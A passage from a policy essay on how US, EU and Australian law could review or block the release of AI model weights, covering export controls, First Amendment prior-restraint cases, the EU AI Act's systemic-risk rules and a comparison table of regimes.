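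However, the order cut those users off from the two models entirely, not just from particular answers. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes an essay in which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when and by what standard to use it. A company that lost access has sued, so a court may decide how far the power extends. The Commerce Department has had the same difficulty with chips. In November it issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, which suggests that its existing rules had not clearly covered remote use.

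American export law is strongest when a model's weights are unpublished, which is also when its developer can most easily correct a mistake. If Anthropic had published the weights of its two models a week before the order, the exclusion for published software would have made the order harder for officials to impose.

### Whether weights are speech

A law that let an agency block publication would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Opponents would call it a prior restraint, a government order that blocks expression before it happens. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. They are more willing to allow punishment after publication, but that does little to limit the harm from a released model, because nobody can recall the file.

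The best-known case about code involved Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. Encryption then counted as a munition. According to an article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, the State Department refused to let him publish either the program's source code or his paper about it. A district court held that both were speech. In 1999 a panel of the appeals court also ruled for him, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling.

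*The open weight paradox* overstates the legal protection for code when it claims that courts have consistently treated code as protected expression and prior restraint on it as subject to strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. SAN describes a narrower protection, which depends on whether the code resembles ordinary communication and whether its expressive value outweighs its function. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did.

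Weights look less like speech than source code does, because programmers read source code to learn from it, while nobody reads billions of numbers for their meaning. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on sending weights concerns the dangerous things they make possible rather than their expression, since they generally express nothing. Another Lawfare essay replies that language models are made from expression and model it, so they have a good claim to be treated as pure speech and receive strict scrutiny. Its argument would still allow regulation if legislators were precise about what they were regulating.

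The first argument seems stronger for a model that can break into computers, because it acts on a machine much as the DVD program did. The argument is harder to apply to biology. If reviewers hold back a chatbot because it explains too well how to make a virus, they are objecting to what it tells people, and a judge might see that as a restriction on content. Holding back Tern would be easier to defend as a restriction on function, because Tern designs viral shells and does not hold conversations.

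Courts can temporarily block even clearly protected speech when the danger is great enough. In 1979 the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design even if a private citizen works it out without government help. A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The case suggests that judges might block publication of something that could help cause a catastrophe, at least when Congress has passed a specific statute. Congress has not passed one for model weights. Many attempts to withhold a model would also end as this case did, with somebody else publishing an equivalent.

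Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any system that licenses them to include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because a court could otherwise strike down the system years after developers and reviewers began relying on it. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censors. The Court required a censor who wanted to ban a film to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it. Any ban before the judge's decision had to be short, and the decision had to come quickly.

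Applied to weights, those rules would change the review sketched earlier for Tern. The agency could still take a fixed period to test the model, but to refuse publication it would have to persuade a judge, instead of leaving the company to appeal. This matters because when tests are inconclusive, as they often are for altered weights, the side with the burden of proof loses. The agency would also need clear published standards, since a developer cannot challenge a threshold it has never seen. The classified tests and unpublished framework of 2026 would therefore be a poor basis for a licence.

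Duties to disclose information are easier to defend. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal found that the law probably did not violate the First Amendment because it gives customers information about a product they may use, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A duty to publish safety test results could rest on the same argument. A duty to give an agency a confidential dossier would need a somewhat different argument, because customers would never see the dossier. But that duty would not stop anyone from publishing a model. Congress could therefore require developers to test and report with much less legal risk than if it let officials refuse permission to release a model.

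### The European Union

The European Union relies on access to its market to enforce the AI Act. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on that market, including a Chinese or American company that gives the model away.

The EU's AI Act partly exempts developers of open models. If the licence is genuinely free and open and the weights are public, they do not have to prepare the technical documentation required for other general-purpose models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

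The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model before training ends, while the developer can still change the training data. American law has no comparable notification requirement.

The threshold misses some capable models. A common estimate of training computation is six calculations per active weight for each token of training text. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model from which it built R1, uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By this estimate, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities justify this, but officials would first need to notice the model.

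The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

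The developer does not need the European Commission's approval before release. It runs its own tests and publishes when it is satisfied with the results, and the Commission can intervene afterward if it disagrees. Intervening after release works reasonably well for a hosted model, but an order to recall published weights would not remove the copies people already had. The threat of a fine might still make a developer more careful before release if it has European revenue to lose.

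### Australia's law on publishing technology

Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 makes it an offence to publish technology from the military part of the country's export control list, the Defence and Strategic Goods List, without the defence minister's approval. People may normally publish technology from the dual-use part without approval, but the minister can forbid a particular publication that would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations.

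The act applies no matter who paid for the research, so it covers the kind of work that US rules tied to grants miss. It also does not require every scientist to apply for permission. A law on model weights could work the same way, requiring approval for a very small class of models and letting developers publish the rest unless officials objected. Officials drew up the act's list with weapons, materials and equipment in mind, so they would probably have to add an entry before the act could cover a general-purpose model.

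The Australian minister can forbid a publication of dual-use technology only if he or she learns of it in time. That is harder with model weights, which a company can upload in an afternoon, than with a journal article, which may spend months in peer review. A duty to notify like Europe's would solve that problem, and a power to forbid like Australia's would let the European Commission block a model before its release, which it cannot do now. A country with both could review a few dangerous models without licensing the others.

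| Regime | Trigger | Reviewer | Power to stop a release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and August framework | High hacking ability, if the developer volunteers | NSA and other federal officials | None | Reportedly left out |
| US export law | Export of listed technology, or a direct order | Commerce Department | Yes, by requiring a licence | Largely exempt once published |
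| American AI Security Act (bill) | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | NSA | Yes, unless it misses its deadline | Treatment unclear |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training calculations, or designation | The developer, then the Commission | No approval needed, but the Commission can order withdrawal | Full safety duties if the risk is systemic |
| Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act | Publication of listed technology | Defence minister | Yes | Covered only if the list includes them |

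Existing laws probably would not cover Tern. It is too specialized to be a general-purpose model under the European act, it has no hacking ability, and American export law would largely stop applying once the company posted the weights. The House bill concerns broad foundation models and might not cover it either. Existing law is therefore least able to reach the kind of model that Bloomfield and colleagues designed their review for, and an agency would need a new statute before it could require access to the weights.
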